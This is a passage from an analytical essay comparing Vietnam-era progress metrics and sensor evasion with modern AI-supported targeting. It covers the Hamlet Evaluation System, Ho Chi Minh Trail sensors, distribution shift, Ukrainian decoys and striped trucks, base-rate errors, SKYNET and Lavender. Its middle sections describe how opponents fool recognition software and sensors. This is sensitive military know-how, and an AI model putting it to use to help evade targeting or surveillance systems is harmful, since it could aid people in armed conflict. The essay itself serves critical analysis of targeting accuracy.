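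Pool and colleagues concluded that HES was "basically sound" for districts and for the country, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. They did not trust individual indicators in individual hamlets. The security figures justify some confidence, although a correlation of 0.53 means that the two sets of grades shared only about 28% of their variation. The advisers' development grades probably did not measure anything the villagers would have recognised. The interviewers could not safely enter any hamlet graded E or controlled by the Viet Cong, so the most dangerous places went unchecked. Leaving these hamlets out probably also lowered the correlations, since agreement is easier to find when a sample includes both the best and worst cases.

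Workload seems to have affected how often advisers agreed with the analysts. Those with fewer than 40 hamlets to grade agreed in nine districts out of ten, and those with 80 or more in two out of five. Seven in ten advisers had trouble fitting what they saw to the form. One indicator depended on how far away Viet Cong units were in travel time, and advisers wondered whether that meant on foot or by motorised sampan. The form also asked how confident they were in their ratings, which could have recorded their uncertainty, but 27 of the 40 considered that question of little or no value.

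HES showed much less sign of the pressure that ruined the body count. Province officials all denied judging advisers by whether their hamlets improved, and only one adviser in 40 admitted to considering how a superior would receive the grades. People may not admit this even anonymously, but Pool and colleagues also found no steady rise in grades over an adviser's tour. On this evidence, HES was a crude measure in 1967, but nobody had yet made it a target. Pool and colleagues warned that if headquarters began to stress the report, advisers might take that as a call to show progress.

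### What Tet did to its credibility

By late 1967 American officials were saying publicly that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure places. That percentage, which came from the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), fell by several points in the month after the Tet offensive of January 1968 and recovered before the end of the year. Many Americans concluded that the official measures of progress had been worthless, and HES lost credibility along with the rest. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) calls HES highly controversial in its own time.

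The attacks did not prove the grades false, because HES mostly graded hamlets and the attackers went for the cities. A hamlet could have deserved its B, with a militia post, a working school and no shooting for a month, while a Viet Cong battalion walked past it at night. The grade could not show whether anybody in the hamlet would report the battalion. Advisers had already complained to Pool and colleagues that the form gave them nowhere to record popular loyalty to the government. The security grades are therefore the best example from Vietnam of a fairly reliable measure of the wrong thing. Officials who quoted "relatively secure" as if it meant "on our side" were claiming something the advisers had never measured.

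### The analysts' defence

The people who worked with these figures knew their limits. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon's Southeast Asia analysis office, combined body counts, hamlet grades and written reports in a bimonthly review and looked for patterns over time. He later acknowledged that the data were poor and that the attrition strategy had made enemy numbers a prime test of success. But he maintained that the method was workable. No alternative covered the whole country every month, and without these figures officials would have relied on anecdotes and the impressions of whoever had visited last. McNamara held that "things you can count, you ought to count", but conceded that some things could not be counted.

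The usual argument for relying on trends is that a constant bias cancels out. If advisers always grade half a letter too high, a rise from C to B is still a real rise. Pool and colleagues made this argument, but some of their own findings weaken it. The command revised the form in May 1967, and in June between 68% and 91% of advisers changed grades, depending on the region, far more than in most other months. The new form presumably accounted for at least some of these changes. Pool and colleagues also proposed that advisers put an asterisk beside a new grade when it reflected better knowledge of the hamlet rather than a change in it. Without the asterisk, a national trend mixed real changes in the hamlets with what a few hundred American officers had learned about them. From 1969 a new version of HES had advisers answer set questions, from which a computer worked out the grades. This left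 less to the adviser's judgment but made comparison with earlier years harder.

The defence is still a good one for HES as a tool for analysts. *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (Bithorn, 2014) urged commanders in Afghanistan to adopt something similar because their own metrics focused too much on enemy activity. But the defence does little to justify the single percentage that officials gave the public without the caveats.

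### Speed and volume as measures of AI targeting

Advocates of AI-supported targeting tend to cite three numbers: the targets a force strikes in a day, the minutes between detecting a target and deciding on it, and the staff the software saves. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst Arquilla describes a US Air Force goal of using AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour and calculates that this would leave under four seconds for each decision. At the roughly 500 targets a day he gives for the 2026 war in Iran, each decision would get just under three minutes.

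Those divisions assume that one team considers one target at a time. If 50 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have 2.4 hours per target at 500 targets a day. Judging how carefully anyone checked the targets therefore requires the number of reviewers and the time each spent, not just the rate of strikes.

Staff cannot tell from the number of targets struck per day whether they identified the targets correctly, whether destroying them mattered, or who else died. The number also depends on the length of the target list, which a force can extend by accepting weaker nominations.

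The average number of minutes from detection to decision does not show how people used that time. It falls when software finds the right map faster, but it also falls when an officer skips a second look at a truck. It may exclude target nominations that an officer rightly refused.

Measuring **staff saved** leaves out what those staff used to do. Some copied coordinates from one screen to another, a job not worth keeping. Others may have noticed when two reports came from the same intercepted call.

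Speed is still a reasonable thing to measure. The gunners near Pleiku probably missed people because they fired too late, and an hour saved can also be used for checking. The resemblance to Vietnam is a hypothesis, and the Vietnam cases suggest that it is more likely to hold for some measures than for others. Software records times automatically, so officers would find them harder to falsify than a count of bodies in a jungle. The more likely danger, as with the HES security grades, is that people will take an accurate figure as the answer to a different question. Strike totals seem more exposed to Goodhart's law, because a commander can always raise them by approving more strikes. But setting a goal doesn't mean officers are rewarded for meeting it, and Arquilla, in an opinion essay, gives no case of an officer gaining a promotion or a medal for strikes per hour.

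Evidence could settle much of this. It would help to know whether officers' evaluations or contractors' payments depend on speed and volume, and whether officers who refuse many nominations are penalized for it. The most useful evidence would come from independent investigators examining a random sample of strikes from slow and busy weeks. The comparison with the body count would be a good one if the share of wrong targets rose with the pace while briefings still covered only the pace, and mistaken if that share stayed level.

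## How opponents learn to mislead sensors and models

American officials in Vietnam sometimes misread figures that were fairly accurate. An opponent that understands how a system finds targets can also make the figures themselves wrong by changing its behaviour. Opponents adapt in four main ways: they avoid the sensors, destroy them, feed them false signals, or accept and replace their own losses.

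Each form affects the records differently. A truck that avoids the sensors leaves no entry, like the traffic on unknown roads in Laos, while a destroyed sensor goes quiet, which operators can notice. A decoy adds an entry for something that isn't there. When an opponent absorbs its losses, the records can be accurate and still reveal little about whether the opponent is running out of supplies.

### Adaptation on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

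North Vietnam used all four. Its convoys avoided attack partly through timing. American daytime fighter-bombers flew home in the late afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts, and the night patrols arrived later. Gunships, the slow, heavily armed aircraft that were best at destroying trucks, could not easily fill the gap. Their infrared and low-light cameras worked badly at twilight, and anti-aircraft gunners could see their black paint against the pale sky. Traffic had peaked after 8 p.m., but in the 1971–72 dry season, Nalty writes, North Vietnam moved much of it to the hours around dusk. The Seventh Air Force tried flying gunships at dusk and dawn at about 12,500 feet, but heavier guns drove them higher, where their sensors were less useful. The Seventh Air Force had abandoned the flights by the end of January 1972.

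Engineers also hid the roads. They hung vines, cut branches and even potted plants over them, and by January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail under cover except at stream crossings. They built new roads that bypassed many of the sensors used to direct air strikes. Task Force Alpha began the 1971–72 season with 160 strings of traffic sensors and had to add 63 more as the routes changed.

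Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control centre in the previous dry season, thought American habits were helping the enemy. Every year the Air Force tried to block the road by bombing much the same choke points. The bombing left each one heavily cratered, but a road still ran across it and the trucks kept coming. In Nalty's summary, Skliar suspected that careful tactics had turned into meaningless ritual. Because the bombs fell in the same places at about the same time each year, North Vietnam knew where to send its repair crews and anti-aircraft guns.

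North Vietnamese soldiers learned to find sensors by watching the aircraft that dropped them. Major General Dinh Duc Thieu believed they could tell a sensor drop from an attack because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object seemed to fall more slowly. They could then search the area and destroy the sensor. The Air & Space Forces Association describes one attempt, captured on a recording that the Air Force played to a Senate committee, in which a work crew chopped down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches and the tree fell on them.

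North Vietnam could also cut off sensors without touching them, because the sensors' signals reached Thailand only through relay aircraft. On 29 March 1972, the day before the invasion of the South, the Air Force moved one relay aircraft's orbit 18 miles west because of the threat from missiles and fighters. Mountains then blocked the signals from important strings of sensors near Ban Karai Pass, one of the main entrances to the trail.

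The evidence for false signals is more anecdotal. Nalty suggests that soldiers may have played recordings of truck noise to some sensors. They also drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to confuse a chemical sensor that detected people. To deceive pilots, they built fake truck parks out of wood and canvas, visible from the air but not suspiciously obvious. They sometimes put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, so that gunfire started a blaze that looked like a newly destroyed truck and blinded infrared sensors. It is hard to establish how often these tricks worked, since a successful one would have been recorded as a real truck.

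North Vietnam could also withstand the loss of trucks. Its allies supplied them, and by one American estimate, factories in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe could produce 50,000 a month. Drivers abandoned their vehicles under attack when they had to, which saved people who knew the road. One gunship pilot recalled an aerial photograph, taken less than an hour after a strike, that showed someone changing a damaged truck's tyres. Thayer, the Pentagon analyst, estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail and that more than two-thirds of that reached the battlefield. On those figures, less than 2% of imports were lost or used up on the way (1/20 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7%).

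Adapting still placed a heavy burden on the enemy. An estimated 19,450 engineers and labourers worked on the trail, and many people died there. A system that opponents have learned to evade can therefore still be worth having, but its users would have to measure the burden of evasion, which a count of trucks hit does not show.

The Yugoslav army used similar methods in Kosovo in 1999. It hid real vehicles and set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges for NATO pilots to find. A dummy tank can draw a bomb away from a real tank and then add a false kill to the enemy's damage count.

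### Steady success rates and shrinking coverage

Avoidance is especially likely to cause overconfidence because the system keeps recording the targets that have not adapted. Suppose 1,000 trucks use a trail every season. Sensors detect every truck on a monitored road, and aircraft hit a quarter of the trucks detected. Each season, more drivers switch to roads without sensors.

| | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 |
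|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks on the trail | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trucks detected | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| Trucks hit | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Hits as a share of trucks detected | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Hits as a share of all trucks | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Headquarters can calculate the steady 25% from its own records, but not the falling share in the last row, because the sensors do not count all the trucks. The number of trucks detected falls, which might prompt someone to look for new roads. But headquarters would also expect that number to fall if the bombing were working.

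The recorded success rate can even rise. If the 200 drivers still on monitored roads in the third season are the least careful, aircraft might hit 70 of their trucks. The recorded rate would then be 35%, although aircraft had hit only 7% of all the trucks.

American analysts left themselves open to this mistake. At first they tried to estimate how many trucks North Vietnam had left by subtracting those destroyed from those imported. They dropped that approach once they realised how easily North Vietnam's allies could replace the losses, and in 1969 they tended to compare trucks destroyed with trucks sighted. This comparison left out traffic the Americans never saw, on which the import figures had provided at least a rough check.

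Analysts were better at correcting errors that showed up in the data. Captain Eugene Taylor examined four nights of sensor records from March 1971 and concluded that at most 59.5% of a night's activations came from trucks not already counted that night. Analysts could allow for this double counting once they knew about it, but not for trucks on undiscovered roads. During the 1971–72 season, officers at the centre saw their counts become less accurate as traffic moved to new routes.

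The resulting error may have been very large. Seventh Air Force planners accepted estimates, based on sensor counts, that 135,360 tons entered the trail during the four campaigns from late 1969 to autumn 1971 and that 15,290 tons, or 11%, came out. Thayer estimated that more than two-thirds got through. The two estimates may cover different periods, so undiscovered roads may not explain the whole gap.

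The planners concluded from their figures that North Vietnam had stockpiled enough for only about a month of sustained combat. They assumed it could not significantly increase its large-unit operations while American troops were withdrawing, even if it wanted to. North Vietnam invaded within six months. In the planners' defence, Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime analyst for the Seventh Air Force, later suggested that North Vietnam may have attacked when it did because its supplies were running down.

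### Distribution shift

Machine-learning systems have a similar weakness, because a classifier's test results apply only to images like the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a change in conditions that makes new data differ from the data used to build or test a system. Fog or a new camera can cause it, and an opponent can cause it deliberately, for example with a coat of paint.

A high confidence score offers little protection, because of how many classifiers calculate it. The software gives each label a raw score and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

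confidence in a label = e^(raw score for that label) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) for all labels

Suppose the labels are "tank", "truck" and "missile launcher", and a picture gets raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The formula gives 94% for "tank". If the picture shows a farm building, the software still has to divide 100% among those three labels, and "tank" may still get most of it. The defence analyst Branko Ruzic explains in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that a model's high confidence reflects its training data, which may not match what is in front of the sensor.

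In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, disclosed the failure of an experimental target recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well under ideal conditions. It first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%.

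No opponent had interfered, and Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes this kind of failure to training sets with too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but armed forces cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which help only as far as they resemble what the sensor later records.

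The case is now five years old and concerns one experimental program, and Simpson offered the 25% as a rough figure. It illustrates well how much confidence and accuracy can differ, but it is a poor guide to the error rate of current systems.

### Camouflage, decoys and false signals in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers more recent evidence, though much of it comes from interviews rather than controlled tests. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a think-tank report, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions. But CSIS also reports that AI detects small differences that expose decoys a tired human might miss.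 Both findings may be right, depending on the decoy and how recently developers updated the software.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, estimated in a 2026 Air Force Times article that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where forces are in the open. A system that misses half the trucks is not necessarily overconfident, but staff may wrongly assume that the trucks it finds are the only ones there, as analysts could with the sensors in Laos.

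In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russian trucks had appeared with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas, thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. Striped trucks do not look like the images developers used to train the software, although a human can still recognise them easily.

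Making the software more flexible has its own risks. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy points out that nobody would want a program trained on military buses to label school buses as military too. These are expert judgments about the paint's likely effect and do not establish how many drones it has fooled. An earlier case supports the general idea. Russia put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023, and the next year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it.

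Other tricks can work even if the software recognises shapes perfectly. Defense Express's *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) describes dummy weapons that Russian forces leave in plain view near real ones that are much better hidden. Miller's *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports the use of mannequins. A program that labels a good dummy "launcher" has matched the shape correctly, but it is wrong to assume that anything with that shape is a weapon.

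Opponents can also mislead systems that process intercepted speech. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task at a command post in Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Software can transcribe such a call perfectly and still pass on a false report. Ukraine uses a system called Griselda to transcribe intercepted Russian calls and extract names and places. Its founder estimates that it cuts human labour by 99%, which also leaves fewer people to notice that a caller sounds wrong.

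### How the owners of a system adapt

The side that owns the sensors can adapt too, and it can now do so much faster than in Vietnam. The US Air Force had binoculars with filters that made cloth and some camouflage paint seem to pulsate against the leaves. They worked almost exactly as planned over the trail, but the Air Force had bought only five sets, and the firm that bought out the manufacturer abandoned the project. Software is far easier to copy. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, according to CSIS. Its developers can then update every station remotely.

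Whether retraining in a week is fast enough depends on how often the opponent changes its paint. If it repaints every four weeks, the software is out of date about a quarter of the time. If it repaints weekly, the software is almost never up to date. Humphreys expects a cycle of repainting and retraining, with each new pattern requiring thousands of new training images. RFE/RL had already found pictures of a truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, said Ukraine was also continuously adapting but would not give details.

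Using several kinds of sensor also helps. If a decoy fools a camera half the time and an infrared sensor half the time, and the two fail independently, it fools both only a quarter of the time. CSIS finds that Ukraine is moving towards combining drone video, satellite pictures, sound and text. But sensors do not always fail independently. On the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a can of burning fuel could fool a pilot's eyes and blind the infrared sensor at once. Requiring sensors to agree also misses more real targets. If two independent sensors each detect 70% of the real trucks, only 49% of the trucks will be detected by both.

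Retraining is also difficult because developers need examples of what the software missed. When Zvook fails to recognise a drone, people on the ground still hear it arrive, but a truck that a classifier overlooks may drive away without anyone recording the error. To find such errors, someone has to review footage in which the software detected nothing, or learn about the truck from another source. People are well suited to this review because they can recognise a truck despite painted stripes.

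## Why picking out people by their data patterns produces false matches

Recognition software may miss a truck because somebody painted stripes on it. Software that searches for people can go badly wrong even when nobody tries to fool it, because the people it searches for are rare. The "base rate" is the share of a population that belongs to the group being searched for.

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are fighters, a base rate of 0.1%. A classifier that works from phone records catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

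fighters flagged = 90% of 1,000 = 900

others flagged = 1% of 999,000 = 9,990

share of flagged people who are fighters = 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8%

This classifier sorts about 99% of the population correctly, but a man it flags has only about a one in twelve chance of being a fighter. An officer who is told that the classifier is 99% accurate may wrongly assume that a flagged man is almost certainly a fighter.

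The same classifier's flags would be right much more often where fighters are common. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are fighters, it would flag 90 fighters and nine others, so 91% of its flags would be right. A trial on such a group would greatly overstate how reliable the flags would be across a whole country.

### What a second source adds

Now suppose headquarters acts only on people whom a second source, perhaps a network of informants, also identifies. Like the classifier, this source picks out 90% of fighters and 1% of everyone else, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

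| Evidence | Fighters | Others | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Classifier and one independent source | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Classifier and two independent sources | 729 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Classifier and a program that repeats its flags | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The last row shows how little a second source can help when it draws on the same data as the first. A shopkeeper whose customers include fighters gets calls from fighters. One program flags him for those calls, and another that reads the same phone records will probably flag him too. Even if the second program cleared half of the wrongly flagged people and kept 90% of the fighters, only 14% of the remaining names would be fighters, but the file would still show two sources in agreement.

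Real informants are seldom this accurate, and some denounce rivals. But even a mediocre source can help a lot if its errors are independent of the errors in the pattern matching.

### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on people whose names the attackers do not know but whose behaviour fits a pattern. *Deadly Algorithms*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, describes analysts working out typical "terrorist" behaviour from data and then looking for matches on the ground. The United States never published its list of patterns. Officials told The New York Times in 2012 that the strikes had hit training camps and suspicious compounds in areas militants controlled. Sceptics inside the government objected that men loading fertiliser into a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. Farmers vastly outnumber bomb-makers, so most men loading fertiliser are farmers, even if every bomb-maker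 does it.

The strikes' recorded success depended on how officials classified the dead. According to the same newspaper, the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. The Director of National Intelligence denied in 2016 that the government made this assumption. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* refers to records in which officials listed the vast majority of those killed as "unknown".

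Suppose a strike kills ten men, and investigators establish that three were fighters and one was a civilian. Headquarters records a success rate of 90% if it counts the other six as fighters, but 30% if it counts only the three established fighters as successes. Under the first rule, analysts who chose a poor pattern would hardly ever find out.

Official and outside counts of civilian deaths differed widely. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside the main war zones from 2009 to 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants and 2,372 to 2,581 combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit that compiled press and field reports, put the civilian dead at 380 to 801 for the same period, about six or seven times as many. The totals for all deaths were much closer. MTV Lebanon's *Guns Don't Kill People, Algorithms Do that Now* cites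 a Bureau count of more than 2,400 dead in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia from 2010 to 2014. That period is two years shorter than the official one, but the dispute seems to have been mostly about which of the dead were civilians. Both counts mix signature strikes with attacks on named people, so neither gives an error rate for the signatures.

### How SKYNET searched for couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. Most of what the public knows about it comes from slides that Edward Snowden leaked, including a June 2012 set in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015).

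The analysts started with about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each phone, they calculated 80 features of its owner's travel, contacts and habits. According to The Intercept (2015), another presentation listed suspicious signs such as frequent SIM card changes, overnight trips and a phone that only received calls.

They had seven known couriers to learn from. For comparison, they took 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier, which was reasonable because couriers are so rare. They then trained a "random forest", a large set of decision trees that vote on each case. To test it, they trained it on six of the couriers and checked whether it could find the seventh, repeating this until each courier had been left out once.

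A clearer copy of the slides from the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, gives the false alarm rates at a setting where the program missed half the couriers:

| Method | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% |
| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% |
| Random forest with extra training cases | 0.008% |

Applied to a whole country, these small rates produce thousands of false matches. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) notes that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 people. The lower rate gives 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers, a number chosen only for illustration, the program would have found 50 of them, and at the lower rate about 1% of the people it flagged would have been couriers.

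### The argument over seven couriers

In 2016, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said there were very few known terrorists to train and test a model on. He said the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing.

His first point is stronger. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The seven may also have resembled one another because the agency had found them in similar ways. If so, the test could not show how well the program would find a different kind of courier. Ball's second point was conditional, and the analysts had at least partly addressed it by leaving out each courier in turn. It is unclear from the slides whether they also used fresh random phones for the test.

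The drop from 0.18% to 0.008% deserves more suspicion than it has received. The analysts found extra cases by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. They then used those phones to train a program that looked for travel patterns, so it may have learned partly what couriers did and partly what analysts already expected of them. The extra cases also made the known couriers come somewhat lower in the program's ranking.

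The ranking was still informative. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. But the agency monitors people for many reasons, so this overlap with its earlier suspicions did not establish that any of the 21 phones belonged to a courier.

The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. His job took him to the same places a courier would go and put him in touch with the same people. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied, and gave his number on a terrorism watch list. He had apparently been on that list before SKYNET scored him. An analyst could easily have read the score and the listing as two independent sources that agreed, though both may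 have come from his contacts as a reporter.

It is doubtful that SKYNET ever led directly to a strike. The NSA would not tell The Intercept how it used the results, and the analysts called them preliminary. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but he was not describing this program. A more likely account, according to Just Security, is that human analysts used such results as one of several inputs. Just Security also cites Martin Robbins, who raised similar doubts in the Guardian. The program's search for couriers is another reason for doubt, because intelligence agencies often gain more by following a courier than by killing him, and the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. SKYNET is therefore good evidence of how false matches arise in a large population, but not of how many people died because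 of them.

### Lavender's 10%

Israel's Lavender system had to identify a much larger group. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain that it gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. By Rehak's account, the software starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. The score would then measure resemblance, which is not necessarily the probability that the person is a militant.

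*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gave the first public account of the system, based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on the system, which marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

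The 10% presumably means that about one in ten of the people Lavender flagged was flagged wrongly, or up to 3,700 people. It can hardly be the share of ordinary people wrongly flagged, because a tenth of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants would be far more than the 37,000 flagged in total. If 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, that was about 0.17% of the population, almost the same as SKYNET's 0.18%. But about nine in ten of Lavender's flags were right, because militants were a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers were of Pakistan's.

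The figure still depends on what the officers counted as an error. Abraham reports that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, and reviewers could disagree about whether marking such a person was an error.

Checking that a target is male adds very little, because nearly all fighters are men but so are about half of non-fighters. In the example of the million inhabitants, this check would raise the share of fighters among those flagged from 8% to only about 15%, and by less if the classifier had already flagged mostly men.

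### The denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, telling the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it does score people, and that belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, which contradicts the military's statement. The two accounts of how matches were reviewed could both be accurate, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the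 war, the army cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender match from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked with no confirmation at all, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues call those reports "likely incorrect" in a footnote that cites this investigation. The range of vetting times shows that 20 seconds was not a general rule, and that figure came from one officer. But the Post also found targets that nobody checked, so readers would be wrong to conclude from the footnote that review was generally sound.

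In the worked example, going from two human sources to one raises the share of wrong names from about one in 730 to one in nine. Real sources would give different figures, but dropping the last independent check would do more damage than dropping the one before it.

Soldiers also used face recognition to find the people Lavender had flagged, comparing photographs taken in homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, points out that face recognition can establish who someone is but not whether the law allows an attack on them. If Lavender had listed a man by mistake, a perfect match would confirm only that soldiers had found the man on the list.

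Much less is known about Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites. The Post describes it as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from many other algorithms. An internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. For example, it could not tell when Hamas members were using the word for watermelon to mean a bomb. The reports senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not judge whether two findings were independent.

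### What investigations in 2025 and 2026 added

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then, so the named fighters were about 17% of the total. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The 17% does not measure Lavender's accuracy, because some of the other dead were presumably fighters whom nobody had named, and many more may have died beside a target that the army had identified correctly.

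Abraham and Szor's documentary *'NAZA'* (2026) is named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence insiders as well as earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). More witnesses make it harder to dismiss the first account as the complaints of a few officers, but Abraham worked on both, and anonymous testimony cannot supply an error rate. No independent check of Lavender's scores against ground truth appears to be public.

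### The model's errors and the commander's threshold

Someone has to choose the threshold score at which a person becomes a target. The next table shows invented results for one model at three thresholds, using the same million people and 1,000 fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 80 | 700 | 1,300 | 35% |
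| 60 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The model is the same in every row. A commander who lowers the threshold from 95 to 60 gets about 22 times as many names, most of them wrong. An error rate holds only for the threshold at which it was measured. If the army tested Lavender at one threshold and then lowered the threshold to get more targets, the 10% error rate would no longer apply. The NSA analysts also chose a threshold when they accepted missing half the couriers to keep false alarms low.

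Kahn and colleagues argue that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, part of the usual criticism is misplaced. Commanders who knew that one name in ten was wrong and attacked anyway were not overconfident about the model, if the 10% error rate was right. They had accepted a known risk to other people, and a better-calibrated model would not have changed that decision. They would have been overconfident if they treated each name as certain, or kept relying on the 10% after relaxing the threshold or the checks. Officers said they treated the output "as if it were a human decision", which suggests that some did treat each name as certain. That would be automation bias.

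The law sets no numerical threshold. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not define how much doubt is enough. At the time SKYNET became public, the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected even that presumption. Under the manual, commanders were to decide in good faith based on the information they had.

Commanders also decide how many bystanders they will accept killing, regardless of how accurate the model is. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the recent war. Under that limit, strikes based on a list with no false matches could still kill thousands of civilians.

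Political pressure can push all these limits in the same direction. In the strongly argued essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By the 35th day, it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the targets the government wanted. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not show how many of those targets came from lower thresholds and how many from faster analysis.

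The Israeli military maintains that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The tools could have made targeting more accurate without reducing harm. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. Suppose the analysts were wrong about 20% of their targets and the system was wrong about only 5%. The analysts would have nominated 10 wrong targets a year, and the system would have nominated 1,825 if it kept up that pace.

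## Why institutions trust a targeting system more than its record allows

Israeli officers who treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision may have shown automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. An officer with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, which is often the officer's own judgment.

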